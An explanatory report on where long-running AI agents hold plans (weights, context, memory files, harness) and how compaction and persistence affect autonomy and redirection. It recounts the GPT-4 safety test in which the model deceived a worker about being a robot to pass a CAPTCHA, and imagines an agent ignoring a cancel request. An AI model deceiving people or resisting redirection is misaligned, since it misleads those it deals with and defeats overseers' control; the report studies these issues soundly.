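# Continual learning and persistent plans in deployed AI agents: whether holding a plan in context or in weights changes autonomy

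## What an AI agent carries from one step to the next

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, edit files, query databases and send messages. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. Agents now work on a single task for hours or days, so a plan made in the first hour has to remain available until the last. The plan can be kept as text that the model rereads at every step. It could also be stored in the model's weights if someone kept training the model after its release. Whether this difference affects how independently an agent acts depends on what each part of the agent can store, for how long, and who can change it.

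Suppose a company tells an agent to move its records from an old database to a new one over 30 days, with one rule: "delete nothing until I confirm". The job is long enough that the instructions from day 1 will not be in the model's context on day 20 unless something puts them there.

### Weights, tokens and context

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for calculating with them. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer in the publication Transformer, describes the weights as the strengths of connections between artificial neurons. They start random, and training adjusts them until inputs lead to useful outputs. If the migration agent can write a correct database query, that skill comes from its weights.

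The model works on tokens, units of text that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. It uses the tokens so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the calculation again. The model's context is everything it can read during this process (instructions, history, tool results, its own output), and the context window is the maximum length of that context. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page for developers using its Claude models, compares the window to working memory and gives its size as one million tokens for the newer models.

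The model is usually written as a policy, π_θ(· | c), which assigns a probability to each possible output given weights θ and context c. As Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, experience can therefore affect the model's later behaviour only by changing the weights or the context. Adding text to the context requires no training and can help on the very next task, but the text takes up limited space and makes each call more expensive. Changing the weights uses no context space, but it is expensive, and an update that helps with one task can hurt others.

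### Why the weights stay fixed after release

Developers save a model's weights from time to time during training, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. A released model is normally one checkpoint under a public name, and its weights then stay the same. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* guarantees that the company does not update the weights of an existing model ID and that a changed model gets a new ID. The guarantee does not cover the systems around the model, such as safety classifiers, request routing and the software that picks tokens. These can change, sometimes with small effects on behaviour.

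The main technical reason for leaving the weights unchanged is catastrophic forgetting, which McCloskey and Cohen described in small neural networks in 1989. A model relies on the same weights for everything it has learned. Training on a new task changes those weights, and because nothing in the training objective preserves earlier skills, performance on old tasks can collapse. Safety training is just as vulnerable. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, notes that a model's refusals of harmful requests depend on the same weights that later updates would alter. Some experimental evidence supports this. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), cites a benchmark called TRACE in which training on a series of new tasks eroded both instruction following and safety alignment.

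Transformer notes that if every conversation changed a model's weights, malicious users could train it to be racist, and even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training. So a correction typed into a chat today leaves the weights of nearly every frontier model unchanged, although a few products now train on what their users do.

Thousands of instances of a model, each a running copy with its own context, can run on the same fixed weights at once. The migration agent is one of these instances. An instance at another company has the same skills but none of this company's records.

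### The harness and its loop

A model by itself produces one output and stops. The harness, the ordinary software around it, turns it into an agent by calling it repeatedly. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, the permissions in force, the current folder and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool. If it returns a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final message.

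In the January 2026 version that Bolin describes, Codex re-sends the entire history with each call, so the server does not need to keep any of it between calls. The agent therefore carries a growing piece of text from one step to the next. Codex has a tool for updating the task plan, and the plan that the model writes with it becomes another entry in that text.

The context window limits how long the text can grow. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it answers the user. If each call and its result took 2,000 tokens, 500 calls would fill a million-token window, and a database migration could easily make that many in a day. Harnesses use compaction to replace a long context with a shorter summary. Starting a new session loses more than compaction does. In a passage that VentureBeat quotes, Anthropic's engineers wrote that "each new session begins with no memory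 of what came before".

### Where something can persist

Anything that survives such a break has to be somewhere else. The table lists the possible places, with the migration agent as the case.

| Place | What it might hold for the migration | How long it lasts | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | General skill with databases and code | Until the developer retires that version | The developer, or anyone who can train a copy |
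| Context | The request, recent queries and their results | One session at most, less if the harness trims it | The user, the harness, the model, and anyone whose text a tool brings in |
| Memory files | A progress log, the rule about deletion | Until someone edits or deletes them | The user, the organisation, often the agent |
| Stored neural activations | The opening of the prompt in processed form | Minutes to a day in ordinary caches | The software that computes them; nobody edits them by hand |
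| Harness | The loop, the permissions, automatic checks | Until the next software update or change of settings | Its developer, and users through settings |
| Tools | Commands that read and write both databases | As long as the connection stays open | The developer, the user, and outside firms that run tools |

A memory file is text that an agent or a user saves outside the context and that the harness loads into later sessions. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People write files named CLAUDE.md, which can apply to one person, a team or an organisation. The agent writes its own notes in a separate folder, and anyone with access to the machine can open, correct or delete them. At the start of a session, the harness loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the main notes file, whichever limit comes first,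 and the agent has to look up the rest.

Stored activations are the intermediate results, called key-value states, that a model computes for each token of a prompt and uses while writing. OpenAI caches these states so that a later prompt with the same opening costs less. Its recent models keep them for at least 30 minutes by default, or at least 12 hours if the developer pays more; some older models allow up to 24 hours. This is hardly memory in the everyday sense, because the cache works only if the new prompt begins with exactly the same content, and the model could compute the states again from that content. Losing the cache makes the next prompt slower and more expensive to process, but no information is lost.

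Researchers have built a more ambitious version called Cartridges, in which training produces a compact set of key-value states that stands in for a collection of documents. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested Cartridges and a related compression method on tasks that arrive in sequence. Both methods improved efficiency but did little to improve the ability to learn new tasks.

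The harness and the tools deserve more attention than they get, because either can change an agent while its model and notes stay the same. Bolin mentions that an outside tool server can change the tools it offers mid-conversation. The migration agent could therefore gain a new way to delete records on day 12 without anyone at the company deciding it should. The harness can also crash and be replaced. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the company's hosted agents, which have a log of every event stored outside both the context and the harness. The new harness fetches the log and resumes from the last event.

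Information stored in any of these places can affect the *model's* output only through the two routes in the notation above. A memory file or a log has no effect on the model until the harness puts some of it into the context. The *agent's* actions also depend directly on the harness, which can block an action that the model has chosen.

### What counts as continual learning

In the broad sense, continual learning means persistent updates to an agent during deployment, whether to its weights, its memory or its tools. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, writes this as one equation:

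(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the agent's weights, s is whatever the agent retains outside them, e is the latest experience, and U is the procedure that turns experience into an update. If the weights are frozen, only s changes.

An agent is good at continual learning if it updates constantly, learns useful things efficiently from what it sees, and does not severely forget what it could do before. Memory files do best at avoiding forgetting, because a new note leaves the weights unchanged, though a careless edit can still erase an old note. A single saved correction can also help as soon as the next session. But memory files count as a weak form of continual learning because the agent saves only what it judges worth saving, little of that loads automatically, and the model may read a note and fail to apply it.

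It is less clear how weak learning from retained text is. Mirtaheri and colleagues had a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, work through 109 tasks in four environments. Replaying its past attempts in the context raised average success from 28.8% to 49.4%, and adding weight updates raised it only to 51.6%. Retained text therefore accounted for most of the improvement, at least over short streams of closely related tasks. *Continual Learning Exam* reports less encouraging results. Its agents kept notes and skills across a series of linked assignments while their weights stayed frozen. The best of them, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels even with feedback and a second try. Anthropic has since released stronger models, and the low score may partly reflect how hard the assignments were.

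Many people would not call any of this continual learning. *Continual learning for AI agents*, from LangChain, which sells tools for building agents, notes that most discussions of continual learning are about updating a model's weights. *What Is Continual Learning?*, from Arize, another software vendor, defends that usage. It argues that if only the notes or the prompt changed, no model was trained, so forgetting in the technical sense cannot occur and the system is just a feedback loop around a fixed model. The publication Transformer compares such a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

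Hou and colleagues trace the narrow usage to the classical field's assumptions that learning happens in a training stage before release and ends up in the weights. They regard these assumptions as features of the setting in which the field developed, with no necessary tie to its goal. The narrow usage does draw attention to forgetting, a real problem that makes weight updates hard and that notes largely avoid. But it leaves out most of what agents now use to carry information forward. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run persistently, finds that they adapt mostly through retrieved text and records kept in tools, and seldom through training.

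An agent can carry information from one step to the next without learning, by any useful definition. A line in the migration log that reads "tables 1 to 240 copied" lets the agent continue the work but doesn't make it better at it. A line recording that this company writes dates with the day before the month does, because it will improve every later table. *Continual Learning Exam* likewise separates persistent state from evidence that an agent has become more capable.

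### The migration on day 20

By day 20 the original conversation is no longer in the context, and the current instance may have started that morning. To continue properly, it needs the goal, the remaining steps, the reasons for earlier choices, and the rule.

The goal fits in a sentence or two, provided someone wrote down which records are in scope and what counts as moved. The agent can partly recover the remaining steps by comparing the two databases to see what is missing, but this is slow, and a table that is present may still be wrong. For such projects, Anthropic's *Memory tool* recommends that the first session create a progress log and a checklist, and that every later session read them before doing anything else and update the log before it ends. An item counts as complete only after an end-to-end test. The tool's standard instruction tells the model to assume that its context could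 be reset at any moment.

The reason for a decision is easier to lose than the decision itself. For example, on day 6 an agent might find the same customers listed under two sets of identifiers and keep the older set because the billing system depends on it. If the log records the choice without the reason, the instance running on day 20 may take the old identifiers for a mistake and replace them.

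The rule is the most fragile of the four because nothing in either database shows that it exists. An agent will soon notice if it has lost its checklist, but if it has lost "delete nothing until I confirm", it sees only an old table that has been fully copied and seems ready to delete. It also needs to know whether the confirmation has come, and from whom. According to Anthropic, an instruction given only in the conversation can disappear after compaction in Claude Code, whereas the harness reloads the project's main CLAUDE.md file from disk. The model will probably follow a rule in that file, but nothing forces it to. To enforce the rule, the company would have to remove the agent's permission to delete or add a hook, a small program that the harness runs at a fixed point and that can block a command regardless of what the model decides. A hook that checks only for the word DELETE would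 still let through a script that overwrites the table.

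## What counts as a plan, a goal and autonomy

By day 20, the migration log contains several kinds of text, including a goal and a plan. "Every customer record in the new database, nothing lost" is the goal, the outcome the company wants. "Copy the customer tables, then the invoices, then switch billing over on the last Sunday" is a plan, an ordered set of steps towards that goal. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025), a formal vocabulary for describing agents, makes the same distinction. In its example, a student's goal is a computer science degree, and the plan is to enrol, attend courses and sit exams. A student who fails an exam changes the plan but keeps the goal.

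The line between a plan and a goal moves with the level of detail. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, describes an agent whose goal is to feed a family of four for a weekend. Buying the ingredients is a step in the agent's plan, but it is also a subgoal with steps of its own. Most long plans consist largely of subgoals.

An agent also has dispositions, skills and stored facts. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. If the migration agent counts the rows after every copy, whatever the log contains, it has a disposition to check. A skill is something the agent can do, such as writing a correct query, even if it never does so. A stored fact, such as the company's date format, describes the world and gives no reason to act until someone combines it with a goal.

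An agent can follow an old plan after a fact behind it has changed, even when both appear in the same piece of reasoning. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), researchers edited the finished reasoning of small agents that had to treat locked and unlocked files differently. In one case, the edited text listed a file as unlocked but still contained the old conclusion not to touch it, and the agent acted on that conclusion. On average, the edits pushed two models towards the action that fitted the new fact, but only about a quarter as strongly as replacing all the reasoning did. So if the company corrects a fact in the log on day 12, it should also check the steps that the agent had already derived from it.

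### Intention as commitment

Having a plan involves more than having a list of steps. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) that an intention is a distinct state of mind that can't be reduced to desires and beliefs. A person can rationally want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing there is time for only one, but it would be irrational to intend both.

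In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman gives two reasons for forming intentions about the future instead of deciding at the time: deliberation takes time, and people need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. His example is an intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday. It settles whether he will go, and when Sunday comes he will normally act on it. It also guides his later reasoning. He now has to work out how to reach the airport, and he can ignore the afternoon limousine because he has arranged to meet a friend then. He won't reconsider the intention unless something relevant changes.

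This last feature is the contested one. Donald Davidson, whom Bratman quotes, compared an intention to an interim report, a judgement based on what one knows now that no longer applies if one's view turns out to be wrong. Bratman replies that reconsidering takes time and may upset other arrangements. Someone who arrives at a theatre and finds the tickets more expensive than expected can reasonably go in anyway, even if planning the evening again would have led to a different choice. People do have to reconsider when they learn that a plan is impossible, since nobody can rationally intend what they believe to be impossible. Otherwise they rely on habits, and good habits lead them to reconsider mostly when the benefit is worth the trouble.

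In 1988 Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack published a design for a planning agent, later known as IRMA, which Cariani describes. IRMA stores plans as data and uses a separate filter to discard options that conflict with them. An override lets an unusually promising option through, and to be useful it must take less computation than full deliberation. A typical language-model agent stores its plan but has no such filter. Each time the model reads the plan, it has to exclude conflicting options itself and decide whether to reopen a question.

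None of this establishes that a model has intentions in the full sense. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that these systems have the intentionality or agency that people attribute to them. Philosophers also disagree about the human case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes a rival view in which intending to do something is already being on the way to doing it, with no separate mental state behind the action. Cariani argues that when building artificial agents, it hardly matters whether intentions reduce to something else, provided that they have a distinct role in the design. An experiment can test whether some text or internal state has that role in an agent without settling what intentions are.

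### What a text file has by itself

In a footnote, Bratman says "plan" can mean either an abstract structure, roughly a mapping from circumstances to actions, or the state of an agent who has adopted one. A text file is a plan only in the first sense. It contains the steps, their order, any gaps the writer left, and perhaps a record that someone has decided on the plan.

The file also stays the same until someone edits it. *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning* (Makowski, 2016) distinguishes inertia, the bare tendency to continue unchanged, from reasonable stability, which includes a readiness to reconsider when there is cause. The file has only inertia, so its persistence is not quite resistance to reconsideration. If the finance department moves its deadline, the file will still contain the line about the last Sunday, which will then be wrong.

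The rest has to come from whatever reads the file. Ordinary software can do a little of it, such as starting the switch-over when Sunday arrives. Excluding options and telling a trivial change from a serious one are mostly left to the model, which may do them badly or not at all. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) asked models for a plan in a text-based household game, then replayed the same actions with and without that exchange in the context and compared the model's internal states. For Llama-3.1-70B, the difference fell from 0.453 just before the first action after the plan to 0.110 before the second, where 0 means no difference. The plan was still in the context, but its presence had much less effect. This does not show that the model had forgotten the plan, because the replayed actions in both versions already reflected it. In Qwen3, the difference grew over the run.

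### Three tests

When an agent acts as if it has a plan, one can test where the plan is held by deleting the written plan and seeing whether the behaviour continues, copying the text to a fresh instance and seeing whether that instance continues the plan, or giving a contrary instruction and seeing whether the agent follows it or the plan. The evidence should be the log of what the agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) points out that an agent writes both its stated plan and its final report, while the harness records the tool calls.

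*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest experiment on removing an agent's plan. It analysed 21,120 runs of a bug-fixing agent with four models, all now more than a year old. The agent's standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it, and validate the patch. When the researchers removed the plan from the prompt, Devstral-small still went through all four phases in most runs, while the two DeepSeek models mostly just found the code and patched it. Devstral-small apparently had the workflow in its weights, and the DeepSeek models relied more on the plan in the prompt.

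Deleting a plan to test its effect can mislead, however. *The Default Trap* (Li, Ning and Kong, 2026) gave models customer-service tasks in which they could look up either of two records first. GPT-5.6 Luna chose record A 91% of the time with a plan that put A first, 85% with no plan, and only 0.3% with a plan that put record B first. The plan's text controlled the choice almost completely, but deleting the A-first plan hid this because the model usually chose A by default. The default was not a hidden plan, since in a follow-up where A was the first record in a list, reversing the list cut the model's default choice of A from 97% to zero.

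The tester may also not know about every copy of the plan. Mehta and Datta found that later reasoning can restate a plan, so deleting the original leaves much of its content behind. In the migration, the half-filled new database would also be a partial copy.

The cleanest evidence for the copying test concerns single decisions. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports 396 trials that combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, in which the agent had chosen a different action. The action that matched the copied reasoning got a probability of 60% to 67%, compared with 13% to 17% for the action that matched the prompt. Reasoning text can therefore carry a choice into a new setting, though its influence weakened as the model's preference for an action became stronger.

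A fresh instance probably needs more than the text of a month-long plan to continue it. In a separate test by Mehta and Datta, Llama-3.1-70B succeeded in 56.7% of runs with its full history and in 22.0% when the harness kept little beyond the latest messages. When the harness also kept the plan, the model succeeded in 20.7%, which is no improvement. This is weak evidence, because the three conditions differed in other ways and Mehta and Datta report no error bars, but it fits the idea that a fresh instance also needs to know what has been done. If a fresh instance shows the behaviour with no text copied to it, the behaviour most likely comes from the weights, unless the harness or the task supplies it.

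The contrary instruction instead tests how strongly a behaviour resists change. Liu and colleagues told their agents to patch the bug before reproducing it. DeepSeek-V3 often complied, but Devstral-small kept reproducing the bug first, as it had done with no plan. A behaviour that survives deletion but gives way to a one-sentence instruction was only a default. Devstral-small's habit survived both, which is good evidence of a disposition in the weights. Used alone, this test can't show whether a plan is held in context or in weights, because a model might follow a file against its user's wishes or follow its user against its training.

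### Four hard cases

Suppose an agent runs as a new instance each morning, which reads a to-do file and works until evening. The file carries the plan's content, since the instance would probably never recover details such as the date of a switch-over without it. An instance on another machine could take over if it had a copy of the file and the same access. When no instance is running overnight, it seems more accurate to say that the combination of file, weights and harness has the plan than that nothing does, because changing any of them could change what happens in the morning. Nothing is there to act on the plan during those hours, but a sleeping person still has plans, and the agent's weights still exist, with their trained tendency to follow to-do files. Unlike a person, who normally wakes up remembering why they chose a plan, the morning instance has only the reasons that somebody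 wrote down, so it is badly placed to judge when the plan needs rethinking.

Suppose a developer has trained a model to always finish what it starts. There is no text to delete, and every new instance behaves this way without being given a copy of any text. This tendency is a disposition because it specifies no table, date or order of work. The bug-fixing workflow in Devstral-small is closer to a plan because it has ordered steps, but it applies to any bug and starts only when one arrives. In IRMA, such a workflow would belong in the plan library, a catalogue of plans available to the agent that it has not necessarily adopted. The tendency to finish matters most when the model is working from a plan in a file. The same to-do list could be easy to cancel with one model and hard to cancel with another, and a reader could not tell which from the list.

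If many instances work from one shared message board and the board is deleted, work would continue for a while and then gradually stop, because each instance has already read its current task into its own context. While the board exists, a new instance could read it and join in. A contrary instruction given to one instance would stop that instance, while the same instruction posted on the board would reach the others only when they next read it. It may be that no instance ever has the whole plan in its context. People can also coordinate this way. Bratman's flight home has to fit his wife's plan to meet him, but neither needs to know every detail of the other's plan.

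A plan can also exist without any text. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Anthropic researchers in 2025 gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse ending in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Activations representing "rabbit" were present at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model ended the line with "habit" much more often and chose different words leading up to it.

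Maar and colleagues looked for the same thing in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took the average activations at the end of lines with one rhyme, subtracted those for another rhyme, and added the difference to the model's activations at a single token before the second line. This was enough to change the rhyme, and often the words leading up to it. Gemma2 9B, for example, wrote "bathed in a golden light" instead of "where true joy will sing". They call this implicit planning. It has a forward part, in which the model represents the rhyme word in advance, and a backward part, in which that representation affects the words leading up to the rhyme.

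Suppressing the activations is roughly like deleting the text, and adding them elsewhere is roughly like copying it, so versions of two of the tests apply. The planned rhyme also meets many of Bratman's criteria for an intention, since it settles the line's ending and narrows the choice of words before it. It is unclear whether the plan resists reconsideration, because the experiments overwrote it and never gave the model a reason to change it. The plan also covers only one line. A migration plan held in activations would be lost at the end of a session unless software stored the activations or the model recomputed them from text.

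### Three parts of autonomy

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines autonomy loosely as the degree to which an agent operates independently of human direction and oversight. It treats autonomy as a feature of the whole deployment, which depends on the model, the user and the product. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues instead inspect the code that runs an agent and score it for impact and oversight. Neither approach separates three things that a persistent plan might affect independently: how long the agent acts without human input, how much it chooses its own subgoals, and how hard it is to redirect. Four imagined versions of the migration agent show how these can vary.

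| Version of the agent | Time without human input | Discretion over subgoals | Resistance to redirection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed checklist for 30 days, stops when told | High | Low | Low |
| Chooses its own steps for 30 days, stops when told | High | High | Low |
| Designs the whole migration, waits for approval every hour | Low | High | Low |
| Copies one table in ten minutes, ignores a request to cancel | Low | Low | High |

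People's use of agents already shows some of this separation. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code from late 2025 and early 2026, new users had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had given up approving each step but kept the ability to step in. The interruption figures measure how often people intervened, not how readily the agent changed course.

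An agent can exercise discretion even in a short run. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) discusses a safety test in which GPT-4 had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and asked a freelance worker to solve it. When the worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot, the model wrote in its private reasoning that it should not reveal that it was. A human had set the goal, but the subgoal of hiding this arose within a few messages.

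Resistance to redirection is different from the stability that Bratman describes, though the two are easy to confuse. An agent is stable in his sense if it doesn't reconsider its choice of identifiers every morning, and it couldn't finish a month-long job without that stability. It can still treat an instruction from its owner as a sufficient reason to change course. Resistance can also come from outside the model, for instance if the harness delivers new messages only after each table is complete. If "stop" arrives when the agent is halfway through a table, finishing that table may be the safest way to obey, so a short delay is weak evidence of resistance. The agent would be resisting if it read the message and then started the next table.

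## Plans held in context: long windows, summaries and memory files

A plan in the context steers an agent because the model uses the whole context each time it writes a token. While a migration agent's prompt contains "copy the customer tables, then the invoices", that line can influence every query the agent writes. Longer contexts need more memory and cost more money, so harnesses regularly replace them with summaries. These summaries usually keep a plan's remaining steps but often lose the rules for carrying it out.

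### How earlier text affects the next token

Models use earlier text through attention, a calculation that runs in each of the model's layers. For every token in the context, a layer calculates two lists of numbers, a key and a value. Roughly, the key encodes what the token is relevant to, and the value encodes the information it can contribute. To produce the next token, the layer calculates a third list, the query, from the latest token and compares it with every key so far:

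aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

output = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

Here q is the query, kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of token i, d is the length of each key, and aᵢ is the share of attention that token i gets. A token whose key closely matches the query gets a large share, and its value counts for more in the output.

A rule from 600,000 tokens ago can directly affect the next action. But the shares of attention add up to 1, so every query result and error message in the context reduces the share left for the rule. A plan can be in the context and still have little effect, as Mehta and Datta found when a plan's influence on Llama-3.1-70B fell sharply after a single action.

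### What a long context costs

The model stores the keys and values so that it does not have to calculate them again for each new token. Suppose a hypothetical model has 60 layers with 8 key-value heads each. (Heads are copies of the attention calculation that run side by side.) Each key and each value in a head has 128 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes. One token then needs:

2 × 60 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 245,760 bytes

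The first 2 accounts for each head storing both a key and a value. The total is about 0.25 MB per token, or about 246 GB for a million tokens, which is roughly three times the memory of an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI. Instances on the same machine can share one copy of the weights, but each needs its own keys and values wherever its context differs from the others'. A 500-token plan takes up only about 0.12 GB of the 246 GB, and the rest goes to queries, results and reasoning.

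Developers also pay for every token in the context on each call. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, or $0.20 per million if they are already cached. Once the migration agent's context reaches 500,000 tokens, each call costs at least $4 without the cache and $0.10 with it. Over 500 calls, that comes to at least $2,000 uncached or $50 cached. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists double the usual input price for prompts of more than 272,000 tokens.

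### Larger windows and weaker performance

GPT-6 Astra has a context window of 1,050,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists one million tokens for the model of that name, which came out in September 2026. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists 500,000 tokens for several slightly older models and 200,000, or about 500 pages of text, for the models before those.

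Models do not use everything in a large context window equally well. Anthropic warns developers that accuracy and recall get worse as the number of tokens grows, a problem engineers call context rot. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which accuracy fell by 14% to 85% as the input grew, even though all the relevant information was still there. Those studies tested older models, and it is less clear how much accuracy drops in the newest ones.

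The best recent evidence on long agent tasks comes from Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. They varied how full the context could get before the harness summarised it, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have windows of about a million tokens, scored about the same throughout this range. It seems that longer contexts and more frequent summaries either did little harm to these models' scores or had effects that cancelled out. But 380,000 tokens is only 38% of a million-token window, so the result doesn't show how agents perform when the window is nearly full.

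### Compaction step by step

Suppose the migration agent's context has grown close to its limit on day 3. Compaction then usually goes as follows:

1. After each turn, the harness compares the number of tokens in the context with a threshold.
2. When the context reaches the threshold, the harness sends the history to a model, usually the one doing the work, and asks for a summary.
3. The model writes the summary, which might record that the agent has copied 240 tables and that the invoices come next.
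4. The harness starts a new context with the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top), the summary and an instruction to continue. It may also include the last few turns word for word.
5. The agent carries on from the new context and can no longer see the old one.

The threshold for compaction varies a lot. According to Salle and colleagues, most harnesses wait until the window is 90% to 95% full. Inspect, a model-testing tool from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), uses 90% by default. AWS's *Compaction* gives a default of 150,000 tokens for Claude models on Amazon's cloud service, well below the newer models' limit. Some developers compact even earlier to avoid context rot.

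What a summary keeps depends partly on the harness's instructions. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* lists what goes into a summary in Claude Code: the user's requests and intent, key technical concepts, important files and code, errors and fixes, pending tasks, and current work. The summary omits full tool outputs and intermediate reasoning. The list explicitly covers a plan's remaining steps, but it has no heading for a rule such as "delete nothing until I confirm", which gets in only if the model counts it as part of the user's request.

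People can't always check what is kept when an agent's context is compacted. Claude Code's summary is ordinary text, but OpenAI's *Compaction* describes an encrypted item that carries forward the agent's earlier state and reasoning and isn't meant for people to interpret. After the first compaction, a plan held in context can therefore be as unreadable to the user as one held in weights.

Compaction also takes time. In tests with two open models, Chen and colleagues found that it accounted for 26% to 44% of an agent's total running time, because the agent had to wait for each summary. It also introduced errors, about 90% of which were omissions. In a web research task, for instance, an agent was considering three names, but the summary left out the one that turned out to be correct, and the agent never returned to it. Other summaries changed the plan. One agent had to remove calls to a function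 from one file and leave them in another, but in the summary this became an instruction to remove the function everywhere, which the agent followed, breaking the program.

Slipstream lets the agent continue with its full context while another model call writes the summary. A judge model then checks whether the summary contains what the agent needed for the steps it took in the meantime. This raised accuracy by up to 8.8 percentage points and cut running time by up to 39.7%. The method works because most errors have visible effects almost at once. In web research, 97% of errors affected the next step, and in coding, 88% did so within three steps. The method is less suited to a rule that matters only at the end of a job. An agent still copying tables on day 3 won't need the rule about deletion in its next three steps, so the judge would be unlikely to detect that the summary left it out.

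### Plan files and memory files

If the migration agent updates its progress log after each table, the next context can start from an accurate list of steps even if the summary is poor. *Anthropic Context Engineering*, an outside summary of the company's advice, describes a Claude agent that played Pokémon for thousands of steps. The agent kept notes on its objectives, the areas it had explored and its combat strategies, and used them after each context reset. Some harnesses prompt such note-taking. By default, if the model has a memory tool, Inspect warns it to save important content to memory before compaction begins.

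In Claude Code, whether a rule returns to the context after compaction depends on where the user put it. The table shows what happens to the migration rule in each place.

| Where the rule is | What happens after compaction |
|---|---|
| System prompt | It stays unchanged |
| Main CLAUDE.md file of the project | The harness reloads it from disk |
| The agent's own notes | The harness reloads the opening part from disk |
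| CLAUDE.md file in a subfolder | It is missing until the agent reads a file in that subfolder |
| Rule file that applies only to certain paths | It is missing until the agent reads a matching file |
| Skill (a saved set of instructions) that the agent has used | The harness reloads up to 5,000 tokens of it, with a limit of 25,000 for all skills |
| Chat message | It survives only if the summary includes it |
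| Hook | It keeps working, because it is code outside the context |

The table's two middle entries are easy to overlook. If the company puts the rule in a folder for database scripts, the rule will be in the agent's context while it works on those scripts, but may not be there when the agent connects to the database directly after a compaction.

Instructions can also be lost when an agent hands part of its work to a subagent, which has a separate context and returns only its final answer. Anthropic describes subagents as a way to keep large files out of the main context. A subagent normally loads CLAUDE.md, but it starts without the conversation or the main agent's notes, so a rule from the chat reaches it only if the main agent includes that rule in the task. Two of Claude Code's built-in subagents, Explore and Plan, also skip CLAUDE.md to save space.

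### What summaries lose

Salle and colleagues ran the most thorough test so far of how repeated compaction affects capable agents. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tasks from three benchmarks, all in the same open-source harness, OpenCode. In PaperBench, the agent reproduces a machine-learning paper from scratch. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds an existing program without seeing the source code, and in PostTrainBench, it trains a small language model within ten hours. Gemini rarely filled its context enough to need compaction, so its results provide little evidence about compaction's effects.

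GPT-5.3-Codex was the only model whose scores clearly depended on the compaction threshold. On PaperBench, it scored 0.38 when the harness compacted its context at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 or more. It was the oldest model tested and had the smallest window, 400,000 tokens. Newer models may write better summaries, or they may have had more training in continuing from one. The study could not separate these explanations.

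None of the more elaborate compaction methods beat an ordinary summary by the working model, and some were worse. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's PaperBench score fell from 0.59 to 0.43. Saving the complete history to a file and noting its location in the summary did not help either. An agent has to realise that something is missing before it searches an archive, and a short plan file that loads automatically avoids this problem.

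Compaction also lost rules the agent was supposed to follow, which task scores did not show. The ProgramBench task came with three rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. These appeared only in the first message, so after compaction an agent had them in its context only if the summary restated them. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged which rules were missing. One of the researchers checked 110 summaries without knowing the model's verdicts and mostly agreed with them.

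The models differed widely, as the table shows. The compaction counts are averages over all three benchmarks, and the last two columns cover only ProgramBench.

| Model | Compactions per run at 160,000 tokens | Rules missing per summary, out of 3 | Summaries missing all 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 0.51 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 1.76 | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 27.7 | 2.73 | 80% |

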